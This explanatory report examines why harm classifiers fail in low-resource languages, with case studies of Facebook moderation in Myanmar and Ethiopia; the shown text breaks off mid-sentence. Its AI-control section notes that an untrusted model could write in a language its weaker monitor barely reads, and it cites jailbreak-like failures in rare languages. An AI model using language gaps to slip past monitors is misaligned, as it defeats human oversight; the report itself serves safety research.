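# Weak safety monitors in low-resource languages and what they mean for monitoring frontier AI

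## How classifier monitors work and how a language can escape them

A classifier monitor is a model that scores text for harm and triggers a block, a review or an alert when the score passes a threshold. Social media platforms use these monitors to find hate speech and threats among billions of posts. AI developers run them on the requests people send to language models and on the models' answers. The monitors learn from examples, mostly in English and a handful of other widely written languages. They often miss far more harm in a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text and few labelled examples to train on. A language can have many speakers and still be low-resource. Mustafa and Wu (2026) point out in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* that researchers commonly class Bengali as low-resource, although about 230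 million people speak it natively.

### From text to score to action

The software first cuts a message into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each one into numbers. A neural network then computes a score. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) formally defines the task as estimating the probability that a piece of content C violates a policy P, then comparing that estimate with a threshold τ between 0 and 1. Engineers pick τ using a validation set, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training, so that the monitor meets their chosen error target.

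A classifier's score has no effect until another system acts on it. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, one model predicts whether a post is hate speech, and a separate system then deletes the post, shows it to fewer people or sends it to a human reviewer, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022). Different score thresholds can trigger different actions. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, Rosen (2021) wrote that the company set a high bar for automatic removal and that less certain cases were shown to fewer people or sent to reviewers. Similar options exist for language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists logging, filtering or altering text, flagging abnormal activity and shutting the system down.

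Running the best model on every message costs too much, so operators build a chain of models. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes one for video platforms that receive hundreds of millions of uploads a day. A light model filters out whatever looks low-risk, and a more expensive model examines only the rest. Frontier AI developers, including Anthropic, use the same design. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), about a tenth of traffic went to the second stage. Human reviewers are usually the last stage. Meta orders their queue by severity, how fast a post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules, and uses their decisions to train the next version of the classifier.

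The order of the stages matters a great deal for rare languages. Suppose the light model forwards only 30% of the harmful messages in some language, so the stronger model and the human reviewers never receive the other 70%. If the stronger model catches 95% of what it receives, the chain finds 28.5% of the harmful messages, and a better second model can add at most 1.5 percentage points.

### Measures

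Four of the standard measures come from counting what the monitor flagged and what it left alone.

| Measure | Definition | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of truly harmful items that the monitor flags | harmful flagged ÷ all harmful |
| Precision | Share of flagged items that are truly harmful | harmful flagged ÷ all flagged |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless items that the monitor flags | harmless flagged ÷ all harmless |
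| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, from 0 to 1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) |

F1 drops sharply if either precision or recall is low, which makes it a useful summary, but it doesn't show which of the two is low. Some papers multiply it by 100.

Prevalence is the share of all traffic that is harmful, and on real platforms it is very small. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful, based on 540,000 tweets in eight major languages from a single day in 2022, labeled by trained native speakers. Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) counted views instead of posts and estimated that 10 to 11 in every 10,000 were of hate speech. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces about as many false flags as there are harmful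 messages. This is why monitors that perform very well on a balanced test set perform poorly in use. Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall in any of the eight languages, and results were particularly poor for the non-European languages. The classifiers were better at ranking tweets. Roughly half of the hateful tweets fell in the top 3.2% of scores, close enough to the top for human reviewers to reach them.

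Finally, coverage is the share of items in a language that a monitor can score at all. It is easy to confuse with recall but much weaker, because a system can score every message in a language and still miss most of the harm. In March 2026, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* announced systems covering the languages of 98% of people online. Earlier systems had covered around 80 languages. Meta gave no recall by language alongside the 98% figure.

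### Why AI control leans on monitors

AI control is the practice of keeping an AI system safe through monitoring and limits that should work even if the system is untrustworthy. *LLM Wardens* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a second AI watches the first for misaligned actions. Control relies heavily on monitors because it does not assume the first system has good intentions; if training has gone wrong, something outside the system has to detect it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a classifier that screens a chatbot's replies as an ordinary example of monitoring. It lists the harder case, in which humans and relatively trusted weaker systems monitor smarter untrusted ones, as a research frontier. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) names robust classifiers that identify risks in real time as a primary challenge.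 A small, cheap monitor may well handle fewer languages than the large model it watches, in which case the large model can write fluently in a language the monitor barely understands.

### Refusing and flagging

A language model can also refuse a harmful request on its own, because its developers trained it to. An outside classifier is separate software that screens the exchange whatever the model does, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats such external safeguards as a second line of defence. A classifier built to screen a language model's prompts and answers is called a guard model.

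Much of the evidence on rare languages concerns whether chatbots refuse harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites several studies in which chatbots were more likely to act harmfully in languages under-represented in their training data. Mustafa and Wu recount that in one such test, MultiJail, models gave harmful answers about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Such a result doesn't show whether an outside classifier would have stopped the answers, nor does a guard model's poor score show whether the chatbot behind it would have refused.

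The two layers can still miss the same request. If each lets through one harmful request in ten and their failures are independent, one in a hundred gets past both. In a language that both layers were poorly trained on, their failures are no longer independent, and the share that gets past both rises towards one in ten, or higher, because each layer also misses more in that language.

### How scarcity reaches the monitor

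Mustafa and Wu separate three shortages that the term "low-resource" tends to blur. A language may lack data (text to train on), evaluation (safety tests written for it) or institutions (research groups, annotators and community members with a say in how the tests come out). The shortages overlap, and money can relieve them. For example, AfriHate, a hate speech collection in 15 African languages, took more than 20 institutions and outside funding to build.

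A shortage of data in a language affects a classifier most directly through labels, because the classifier learns to recognize a threat or a suicide note from examples that people have marked. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) audited collections of such examples and found no self-harm labels for Hausa on native, translated or synthetic text. The audit also suggests that scarcity does not explain every gap, since it found native misinformation data for Swahili, thanks to an election project, but none for French. Developers of guard models often fill gaps with machine translation. PolyGuard, a guard model for 17 languages, was trained on 1.91 million samples, 77% of them machine-translated from English. The seed data for DuoGuard, which its developers say supports 29 languages, was 81.4% English.

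Scarce pretraining text weakens a monitor at an earlier stage. A model learns languages from a large body of general text before it learns to recognize harm. English safety labels help it recognize harm in a language such as Tigrinya only to the extent that it learned Tigrinya during pretraining, and it learns the language poorly when there is little text.

Tokenization adds to the problem. A tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary drawn from its training corpus. It encodes frequent sequences as single tokens and splits rare ones into fragments, down to individual bytes in scripts the vocabulary barely includes. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, measured fertility, the number of tokens per word, on sentences with the same meaning in every language, and divided it by the English figure to get a premium. With the tokenizer used for GPT-5, the median premium for African languages was 1.88.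 Amharic needed 7.4 times as many tokens as English, and Bambara written in the N'Ko script nearly nine times as many. A monitor with a fixed token limit can therefore process far less Amharic than English, and it must derive the meaning from smaller fragments. The effect on accuracy is less clear. Across ten models and 16 African languages, *The Token Tax* (2025) found that fertility explained up to 52% of the variation in accuracy in some cases and little in others, and the link was statistically significant in about half. Badly tokenized languages also tend to have little pretraining text, which probably explains some of that link.

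An operator can try to avoid these problems by translating each message into English and scoring the translation, but translation mistakes can then affect the score. LinguaSafe, a safety benchmark, reduced the error rate of its Bengali translations from 71% to 12%, but only by having a language model rewrite them and people correct them, which would be too expensive for any platform to do for every message. Translation can also be less reliable for harmful text than for ordinary text. When SafetyBench, another benchmark, used ChatGPT as a translator, ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe passages and altered others.

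### Three kinds of failure

**The monitor returns no score** if it does not support the language. For example, the widely used classifier in Chala's (2026) audit of Ethiopian hate speech cannot process untranslated Amharic or Afan Oromo. If the surrounding software treats a missing score as a pass, every message in that language goes through.

A monitor can give harmful text too low a score because it misses an idiom, insult or threat. Harmful messages then end up scattered among harmless ones. This failure is harder to spot because the system appears to be working. WildGuard, an openly available guard model, reached an F1 of 78.89 out of 100 on Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, but only 2.32 on Tamil, which people use in the same city and on the same platforms. An F1 that low means that precision, recall or both were close to zero.

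**A monitor's threshold can be wrong for a language** even when the monitor ranks messages tolerably well within it, because scores run higher or lower than in the languages engineers used to set the threshold. Vangala and Navya (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, isolated this problem using a small classifier for news topics and tweet sentiment in African languages. Their system labeled an item automatically only when it was confident and otherwise deferred to a person. It was supposed to give a wrong automatic label to at most 10% of all items. To set the confidence threshold, they scored held-out examples by how little probability the model gave the true label, then chose the score that 90% of examples did not exceed.

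With one threshold pooled over all languages, the average was 90%, as promised, but Somali reached only 77.5%. Languages with many examples and confident predictions dominated the pool and set a cutoff too lax for the others. Of the Somali articles that the system labelled by itself, 79.5% were correct. With its own threshold, Somali rose to 94.4%, and the share of articles sent to a person rose from 9.5% to 42.9%. The danger is clearest in tweets in Oromo, a language absent from the training data. Under the pooled threshold, the system still labelled 9.3% of them without help and got 33.8% of those right, about what guessing among three options would achieve.

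These percentages come from topic and sentiment classification, so they are a poor guide to the size of the problem in a safety monitor. The mechanism should still apply, since it comes from how the cutoff is set. The remedy is harder to apply. Vangala and Navya found that 100 to 200 labelled examples per language were enough, but their categories were all common. If 0.1% of messages are harmful, a random batch of 200 will most likely contain no harmful ones, and collecting 100 harmful messages by random sampling means reading about 100,000.

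A misplaced threshold can also make a monitor block harmless text. Some filters block text to which a language model assigns a low probability, on the assumption that attacks look unusual. In a test that Mustafa and Wu describe, filters of this type blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries because the model assigned a low probability to ordinary Bengali.

Each failure needs a different fix. A language with no score needs a model that can process it, and one with low scores needs better training data. Moving the cutoff helps only in the third case. Where the scores of harmful and harmless messages overlap heavily, moving it would overwhelm reviewers with false alarms.

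### Why missed harm looks like no harm

Two hypothetical languages each have 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. This prevalence of 0.1% is close to Facebook's 2020 estimate for hate speech. A classifier monitor works well in language A and badly in language B.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 20% |
| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Harmful messages flagged | 900 | 200 |
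| Harmless messages flagged | 4,995 | 999 |
| Total flags | 5,895 | 1,199 |
| Precision | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| F1 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Harmful messages missed | 100 | 800 |

Someone who looks only at flags will conclude that B has fewer harmful messages, because it has about a fifth as many flags as A. Checking the flags by hand does not correct this impression. Reviewers would confirm 900 harmful messages in A and 200 in B, and they would find B's flags slightly more accurate. Only the last two rows and the recall show that this is wrong, and all three depend on knowing about harmful messages that nobody flagged.

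The error can then reinforce itself. A manager who assigns reviewers based on the number of flags will give B few reviewers. Since reviewers' decisions become training data, the next version of the classifier will also get only 200 new examples of harm from B, compared with 900 from A.

Facebook used to publicise its proactive rate, the share of removed content that its systems found before any user reported it. In 2021 the rate was above 97% for hate speech. But the rate can be high even when the systems miss most harmful content. Suppose the monitor in B finds its 200 harmful messages and user reports lead to the removal of six more. The proactive rate is 97%, and 794 harmful messages are still up. Rosen conceded that the rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and argued that prevalence was the better measure.

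Estimating prevalence means having competent people label a sample of all messages, flagged or not. In B this is slow, because only about one in every 1,250 unflagged messages is a missed harmful one, and it requires reviewers who know the language, who were often lacking in the first place. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a cheaper daily method, in which a language model labels the sample and experts supply a reference set for checking its labels. If that reference set contains nothing in B, and the labelling model is as weak in B as the monitor was, the audit will miss many of the same 800 messages.

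## Facebook in Myanmar, from the violence of 2017 to a test in 2026

Facebook had very few people who could have labelled such a sample in Burmese in August 2017, when Myanmar's security forces attacked the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country. Soldiers killed thousands of Rohingya, burned hundreds of villages and drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh, according to Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022). Facebook was effectively the internet for most people online in Myanmar, and for years it had carried posts that described the Rohingya as invaders and animals. The army was involved in this. *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), by the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, a UN body that collects evidence for courts, examined 43 Facebook pages from July to December 2017 to trace the military's role.

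A separate fact-finding mission, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2017, had already blamed the platform. Time reported in March 2018 that the mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, had said social media played a "determining role" in the conflict. It is harder to say how much of that role came from an inability to read Burmese, because several things failed at once.

### Who could read Burmese

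In 2017 Facebook relied more on people than on software to catch hate speech in Burmese. Reuters' August 2018 investigation, *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*, reported that in 2014 only one reviewer spoke Burmese, a contractor in Dublin. Reviewers in Manila also handled posts from Myanmar, but they worked in English, and one person who worked there recalled telling Facebook, "I don't know the language."

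Facebook hired reviewers quickly once criticism grew. It paid BSR, a non-profit consultancy, to write a *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which recorded 60 reviewers in August 2018. *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018), the company's reply to BSR, put the number at 99 by November.

| Date | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Facebook users in Myanmar | Source |
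|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 | | Reuters |
| Early 2015 | 2 | | Reuters |
| During 2015 | about 4 | 7.3 million | Reuters |
| 2017 | never disclosed | | Amnesty International |
| April 2018 | 5, by one account | 18 million | Amnesty International |
| June 2018 | about 60 | 18 million | Reuters |
| August 2018 | 60 | about 20 million | BSR |
| November 2018 | 99 | | Warofka |

The figures for April and June 2018 are hard to reconcile. Amnesty took its figure of five from a book by the journalists Cecilia Kang and Sheera Frenkel. Reuters counted three full-time Burmese speakers at Facebook's Dublin office in April and about 60 people working for a contractor in Kuala Lumpur in June, so the lower number may leave out contractors. Either way, there were too few reviewers for the number of users. In 2015 there was one reviewer for roughly 1.8 million users, and even with 99 reviewers there was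 only one for about 200,000.

Former staff told Reuters that these reviewers worked through a queue of mostly user-reported posts, often 1,000 or more a day, and that their training favoured leaving posts up. A post that nobody reported was therefore unlikely to reach a Burmese-speaking reviewer. Reporting was also difficult, since the reporting menus were not in Burmese until late April or early May 2018, according to a Guardian article that News Sniffer preserved. Su (2018) conceded in *Update on Myanmar* that users reported bad content in Burmese at a low rate. A Facebook spokesperson quoted in Frontier Myanmar's *Zawgyi to Unicode* described the country's reporting rates for hate speech as among the lowest in the world.

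### Two encodings for one script

Software had a more basic problem than a lack of training examples. Computers store each character as a number, and Unicode is the international standard for which number represents which character. BSR found that more than 90% of phones in Myanmar instead used Zawgyi, a font with its own encoding. Zawgyi assigns many of the same numbers to different characters. The characters can also be stored in a different order, because Zawgyi users type from left to right, while Unicode follows the order of handwriting. The same word can therefore become two different strings of numbers, and text from one kind of phone looks garbled on the other.

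A classifier receives text only as numeric codes, so if it learned a slur from Unicode text, the same slur typed in Zawgyi is a sequence it was not trained on. One remedy is to convert everything to Unicode first, but the software must then work out which encoding the writer used, and the same string can be valid in both. Meta trained a model on text in each encoding to estimate which was more likely for a given string. If that model picks the wrong encoding, the classifier receives gibberish.

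Facebook's *Integrating autoconversion*, an engineering post from September 2019, acknowledged that the split made automatic detection harder and user reports less efficient. The company stopped offering Zawgyi to new users in 2018 and then adapted its hate speech classifiers to handle the remaining Zawgyi text. In the previous section's terms, Facebook's coverage of Burmese could have been nominally complete even though its classifiers could not parse much of the text they scored.

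Even in a single encoding, the models had little Burmese to learn from. Several people whom BSR interviewed doubted that AI could cope with the script or the local context, given how little translated text existed. A Facebook post from August 2017 urged readers to kill every "kalar", a slur for Muslims and people of South Asian descent. Reuters found that Facebook's own translation feature rendered the post in English as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." Reuters also reported Facebook's response that it used a different system to detect hate speech. That objection is fair, because the mistranslation shows how badly one Facebook model handled Burmese in 2018 but is only indirect evidence of how another model would have scored the same post.

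### When a Burmese classifier arrived

Facebook probably first had useful software for detecting hate speech in Burmese in the first half of 2018, months after the worst of the killing. In the last quarter of 2017, the company found 13% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar before any user reported it. By Warofka's figures, that share rose to 52% in the second quarter of 2018 and 63% in the third. BSR, writing in between, reported that engineers were still building AI for Burmese. In November 2018, Warofka announced that Facebook had extended the software to graphic violence and to violent or dehumanizing comments, which it would show to fewer people until a reviewer had looked at them.

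The 63% is a proactive rate, so it leaves out everything that Facebook never removed. Myanmar's low reporting rate also inflates it. Facebook acted on about 64,000 items in the third quarter of 2018 and found about 40,000 of them itself. If user reports had led to half as many removals, the rate would have been 77%, even though the software would have found no more posts.

Victoire Rio, who led the Myanmar Tech Accountability Network, said in Frontier Myanmar's *On social media, cleaning up isn't easy* that moderation errors had visibly increased in that quarter. Rio added that many reviewers belonged to the diaspora and had often not lived in Myanmar since most of the country came online. These reviewers could read the language but might not know what a new insult meant.

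### Posts that people did report

Facebook also failed to act on readable text when the UN's own investigators reported it. The post called a human rights defender a "national traitor" for allegedly cooperating with the UN fact-finding mission, and commenters demanded the person's death in plain terms. The mission reported the post four times with Facebook's standard tool, and each time Facebook replied that it had examined the post and found no breach of its rules. The mission also emailed an official address and got no answer. The post disappeared several weeks later, after a contact inside Facebook stepped in. By then people had shared or reposted it more than 1,000 times, and months later the mission still found at least 16 copies.

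The mission had already found the post for Facebook, so detection was not the difficulty. A classifier with perfect recall would have sent the post to the same queue, unless the company trusted it to delete posts on its own. The Intercept's *Facebook brushed off the UN five separate times over calls for murder* (2018) argued that the company's usual apology for being "too slow" understated the problem, because Facebook's rules had given people an illusion of protection. Copies of the post also survived. BSR noted that most people in Myanmar share a post by copying and pasting its text, so deleting the original leaves the copies in place.

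Rohingya users had similar experiences. Amnesty interviewed six refugees who had reported posts before and during the atrocities, and Facebook had either ignored them or replied that the posts broke no rules. One said he had reported anti-Rohingya content more than 100 times since 2014 without result. Rio, who then worked for a technology hub in Myanmar, told Amnesty that at a meeting in June 2017, Facebook staff had put the average review time at six hours. Rio's team tested this and found that Facebook took more than 48 hours on most of the reports it answered. Many answers came within minutes of the 48-hour mark, which suggested an internal deadline.

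### Ranking or detection?

Amnesty devotes a section of its report to these failures but argues that Facebook's ranking system did more damage than its failure to detect hate speech. The system predicts which posts a person will react to, comment on or share, and places those posts near the top of the feed. Posts that provoke outrage do well, even with people who object to them. An internal memo from December 2019, disclosed by the former employee Frances Haugen, explained that a comment expressing hatred of a post could count in the post's favour. It also mentioned experiments in which removing the models that predict sharing had improved the company's measures of misinformation and hate.

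After deadly riots in Mandalay in 2014, Facebook helped a local campaign against hate speech by releasing stickers with messages such as "Think before you share", which users could post under hateful content. Amnesty cites an activist involved in the campaign who said that the algorithm counted each sticker as a sign of interest and showed the hateful post to more people.

The mechanism is well documented in the company's own words, but the size of its effect in Myanmar is not. Much of the internal material that Amnesty quotes dates from 2019 or later and concerns Facebook worldwide, and the sticker story rests on an activist's observation. Meta declined to tell Amnesty what it had done before 2017, citing litigation. BSR judged the company less harshly, classing Facebook as "directly linked" to incitement through its users' actions, but not as a cause or contributor. Under the UN's principles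 for business, a company that contributes to a harm must help to remedy it, but one that is merely linked to it need not. However, BSR finished its work three years before Haugen's disclosures, and its assessment was not an audit.

The two explanations describe effects that multiply. Suppose that 1,000 hateful posts would each get 100 views, and that a monitor removes 20% of them before anyone sees them. The rest get 80,000 views. Removing 60% would halve that to 40,000, but a ranking system that doubled the audience of the remaining posts would bring it back to 80,000. Speed also matters, because a post removed after 48 hours may already have had most of its audience.

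Changing how posts are ranked can also avoid the language problem. Haugen recommended a return to a chronological feed, which works the same way in Burmese and English because sorting posts by time doesn't require understanding them. The worldwide figures strengthen the case for this approach. One internal document from 2019 estimated that Facebook acted on about 2% of the hate speech on its platform. If that was even roughly right, detection was weak in the company's best languages too, and raising Burmese to their level would have left most hate speech untouched.

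### Eight advertisements in 2022

Digital rights activists told Amnesty that Facebook's moderation in Myanmar had improved after 2018. But The Star's *Hate speech in Myanmar continues to thrive on Facebook* (2021) reported on internal documents showing that the company still had trouble detecting hate speech and misinformation there. In March 2022, Global Witness, a campaign group that also ran a test of this kind in Ethiopia, took eight examples of hate speech against the Rohingya from the UN mission's reports and submitted them to Facebook as advertisements in Burmese. Facebook approved all eight. *Facebook Fails to Detect Hate Speech Against Rohingya, Report Claims* (Strangio, 2022) reported that Global Witness called the company's ability to detect hate speech in Burmese "abysmally poor". Amnesty's description of the test later that year mentioned no reply from Meta.

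Even eight adverts are enough to rule out a good monitor. If Facebook's review had stopped 60% of such adverts, the chance of all eight getting through would have been about one in 1,500. A review that stopped 30% would have let all eight through about 6% of the time, so the test does not show whether the review was useless or merely bad. The examples were also unusually easy to catch, because they were blatant and the UN had already published them as hate speech. But adverts go through their own review before they appear, so the result may not carry over to ordinary posts.

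### A year of posts, reports and appeals

The fullest test of ordinary posts is Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026), for which researchers monitored Facebook, Telegram and TikTok from August 2025 to July 2026. They collected 612 posts that they judged international law would allow or require a state to restrict, weighing six factors, including the speaker's influence and the likelihood of harm. The study focuses on the 232 posts from Facebook, of which 57% targeted the Rohingya and a third targeted Muslims in general.

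The researchers left each post alone for a month. They then reported every post that was still up, using ordinary accounts inside Myanmar with no visible link to the organization, and appealed whenever Facebook rejected a report.

| Stage | Posts removed | Posts still up |
|---|---|---|
| First month, before any report by the researchers | 132 (57%) | 100 (43%) |
| After 100 reports | 3 | 97 (42%) |
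| After appeals against 89 rejections | 13 | 84 (36%) |

Facebook accepted 3% of the reports, rejected 89% and never answered the other 8%. It accepted 15% of the appeals, rejected 76% and left 9% open. If a post was still up after a month, a user in Myanmar had little chance of getting it removed. (One chart in the study gives 140 removals after the reporting stage, but 132 and 3 add up to 135.)

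Facebook rejected most of the reports exactly 96 or 120 hours after submission, and most of the appeals after exactly 156 hours. This pattern held across more than 100 submissions, whereas acceptances came at irregular times. Human Rights Myanmar suggests that Facebook may have closed cases automatically at a deadline, without assessing them. It also lists innocent explanations, such as batch processing, and cannot tell which explanation is right. Rio's 48-hour cluster in 2017 shows that the pattern is not new. If Facebook closed cases unread and then used those decisions as training labels, it would be teaching its classifiers that hate speech in Burmese is acceptable, but nobody outside Meta knows whether it does this.

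The posts are difficult for software partly because of their wording. Three quarters contained slurs or mockery of an identity, 61% accused a whole group of crimes, and only about 1% incited imminent violence, so a filter that looks for explicit threats would miss nearly all of them. But Facebook was not noticeably better at handling slurs. In the first month, 59% of the posts with slurs disappeared, the same share as for posts with collective accusations. Many posts contained both, which makes the comparison less clear.

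### What the 57% can bear

The 57% is an upper limit on the share of posts that Facebook's Burmese classifier removed, not a measurement of its recall. Facebook shows the same notice whenever a post becomes unavailable, so the researchers could not tell whether software had removed it, a reviewer had acted on another user's report, or the author had deleted it. DVB's *Meta's moderation shift leaves Myanmar nationalities exposed to online hate* (2026), a news report on the study, came close to treating the figure as recall when it credited automated moderation with all 132 removals.

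Another bias runs in the opposite direction, because the researchers could collect only posts that were still up when they found them. If software deleted a post within minutes, the post had little chance of entering the sample, so the study would undercount what a fast classifier caught. The sample was also purposive, drawn from keyword searches, Facebook's recommendations and referrals from other groups. The researchers left out the most dangerous posts because they reported those immediately. The study therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower bound on the classifier's recall over all Burmese hate speech.

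The researchers also did not run the same test in English, so the study cannot show how much of the problem is particular to Burmese. The missing comparison matters more since January 2025, when Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that automated systems would concentrate on illegal content and severe violations. Worldwide removals for hateful conduct then fell from 12.2 million in the second half of 2024 to 2.5 million in the second half of 2025, and the share that Facebook found by itself fell from 95% to between 66% and 74%. Some of the 84 posts that stayed up in Myanmar may have been ones that the software could read but Meta no longer wanted it to remove.

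Figures for Burmese alone would help distinguish between these explanations. In 2018 BSR recommended that Facebook publish the prevalence of harmful content and its detection rates for Myanmar or for Burmese, and Warofka agreed that publishing more data would be valuable. Eight years later, Human Rights Myanmar found that the company still reported its enforcement only globally.

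## Facebook in Ethiopia and a 2026 audit of three classifiers

Ethiopia's civil war of 2020 to 2022 raised the same questions about Facebook, this time in several languages at once. The federal government and its allies fought the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), the party that ran the northern region of Tigray. *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions* (Ali, 2026) puts the death toll at about 600,000. Ethiopian media hardly covered the conflict areas, so people turned to Facebook for news, according to experts who briefed the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) cites those briefings and reports that the truce of November 2022 has since collapsed.

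### Two languages out of six

Most public knowledge of Facebook's software during the war comes from Frances Haugen, a former employee whose documents also revealed how the company ranked posts. In October 2021, she told the US Senate that Facebook was "literally fanning ethnic violence" in Ethiopia. *From Detection to Counterspeech* (Chala, 2026) recounts that Facebook's hate speech classifiers then covered only two of the country's six most widely spoken languages. Ethiopia has 128 million people who speak an estimated 100 languages, according to a study quoted in allAfrica's *Ethiopia*.

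Reuters reported the same month that Facebook had no hate speech classifier for Amharic or Afan Oromo in 2020, the year the war began, according to another leaked document. Amharic is the federal government's working language, and Afan Oromo (also called Oromo) has the most native speakers in Ethiopia. Facebook replied that it had since introduced detection software for both, so these were probably the two languages Haugen mentioned. If so, Tigrinya, the main language of Tigray, would have had no classifier.

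The leaked documents contain less about reviewers. Reuters found that Facebook knew it had too few people with both the language skills and the local knowledge to judge posts in a number of developing countries. Chala searched the public documents of Meta, X and TikTok for the size and language skills of their Ethiopian review teams and found neither. Gathimba cites another internal document, on Facebook's preference for "soft actions" over removing hateful posts because it was worried about its engagement metrics. A company with this preference may leave a post online even when it has been accurately flagged.

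In June 2022 Global Witness repeated its Burmese advertising test in Amharic. It submitted 12 adverts that called for the killing of Amhara, Oromo or Tigrayan people, and Facebook approved all 12. Meta replied that it should not have approved them, and cited its work on catching hateful content in the most widely spoken languages, including Amharic. About a week later Global Witness submitted two more, and Facebook approved those too. If the review stopped one such advert in five, all 14 would get through only about 4% of the time. Facebook said it already had software for Amharic, so the test is a good example of a system that covers a language but has low recall in it, at least for adverts.

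### The killing of Meareg Amare

Meareg Amare was a Tigrayan professor of chemistry at Bahir Dar University, in the Amhara region. In October 2021, posts on Facebook called him a "snake" and linked him to the TPLF. Some commenters complained that the posts would only warn him and urged others to act quickly. On 3 November, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home from the university and shot him dead.

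The posts had included photos of him and his home address. His son, Abrham Meareg, says he repeatedly asked Facebook to remove the posts and the company did nothing, according to *What could Meta's US settlement mean around the world* (2026). If that is right, software that failed to read Amharic explains only part of the failure, because a person had already reported the posts to Facebook, much as the UN's investigators had in Myanmar.

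Abrham Meareg sued Meta in Kenya's High Court on 14 December 2022. His fellow plaintiffs are the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organization, and Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty International legal adviser who was falsely called a TPLF agent in viral posts. According to Ali, they are seeking about $2 billion. Their central claim is that Facebook's ranking algorithms spread hateful posts to more people.

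Meta argued that a Kenyan court could not hear the case, because the company is not registered in Kenya and Facebook's terms of service send disputes to the United States. Justice Lawrence Mugambi rejected that argument in April 2025, according to Capital FM's *Kenya's High Court affirms jurisdiction over Meta violations in Ethiopia* (2025), because people at a centre in Nairobi were reviewing posts for Facebook when the plaintiffs filed their petition. Sama, the contractor, stopped that work three months later.

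By late August 2026 the court had not begun to hear the substance of the case. It scheduled a hearing for 12 November on whether the plaintiffs may add new evidence, which Meta opposes. No court has yet decided what Facebook's software did with the posts about Meareg, or whether Meta is liable for it.

### Seven experts and 340 posts

People hired because they speak a language may still miss hate speech in it. Ali and colleagues at the Distributed AI Research Institute studied what else these workers need to know. Over four months, seven people labelled 340 posts about the war. They were activists, journalists and a former content moderator, and together they spoke fluent Amharic, Tigrinya, Arabic and English. The researchers drew the posts from 5.5 million found through keyword searches on X, not Facebook.

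The seven annotators initially disagreed on 71% of the posts, and after five meetings to discuss their differences, they still disagreed on 40%. Knowledge of dialect, slang and recent propaganda proved crucial, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ethiopia*. One post said, in Amharic, "Clean the cockroaches". Readers could recognize this as a call for genocide only if they knew that the government and its allies regularly described Tigrayans as cockroaches. An annotator who had been in Tigray during the wartime communications blackout missed the meaning. Another, who lived abroad and had been archiving such posts, recognized it quickly. In Myanmar, Victoire Rio had worried that reviewers from the diaspora were out of touch, but here the annotator abroad was better informed.

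Another of Ali's examples is "Woyane", which means "revolutionary" in Tigrinya. Elsewhere in Ethiopia and in Eritrea, people may use it for the TPLF or for Tigrayans in general. Moderation rules often protect an ethnic group but not a political party, so the same sentence can be acceptable or forbidden depending on who wrote it.

Such disagreements also affect training labels, which researchers often settle by majority vote. *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray* (Iyer, 2025) reports that when Ali's team compared methods, 51% of the labels from majority voting differed from those the group reached by discussion. Discussion can also produce wrong labels, and in some cases one persuasive person swayed the rest. But voting has a particular weakness in an ethnic conflict. Moderators told the researchers that the larger group in the room wins, whether or not it is correct.

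The team interviewed 15 such moderators, all of whom had worked for a large platform through the same outsourcing company. The moderators said employers tested language skills when hiring but then often assigned people to languages or dialects they did not know. A platform can therefore list a language as supported by human review even if the reviewer on duty cannot read it well.

### Chala's 838 posts

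Chala's audit, published in September 2026, tested three classifiers on this kind of material. Outsiders can run these classifiers themselves, but they cannot test Facebook's own, so the results are indirect evidence about the platform.

Chala collected 951 public posts from Facebook, X and TikTok, written between 2020 and 2025 by political activists, influencers and ordinary users. Two people labelled each post as hate, counterspeech (a reply that challenges hate) or neutral. They settled their differences and dropped posts that did not fit a yes-or-no decision on hate, which left 470 posts in Amharic and 368 in Afan Oromo. Of these 838 posts, 597 were hateful and 241 were harmless.

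The two coders agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.971 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). That is surprising given the experience of Ali's seven experts, and far above the 0.63 that annotators reached in both Amharic and Afan Oromo for AfriHate, the collection of labelled African tweets that Chala used to train one of the tools. The procedures differed, but a gap this large suggests that Chala's posts were mostly clear cases. Classifiers would probably do worse on ambiguous posts.

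Chala tested three classifiers:

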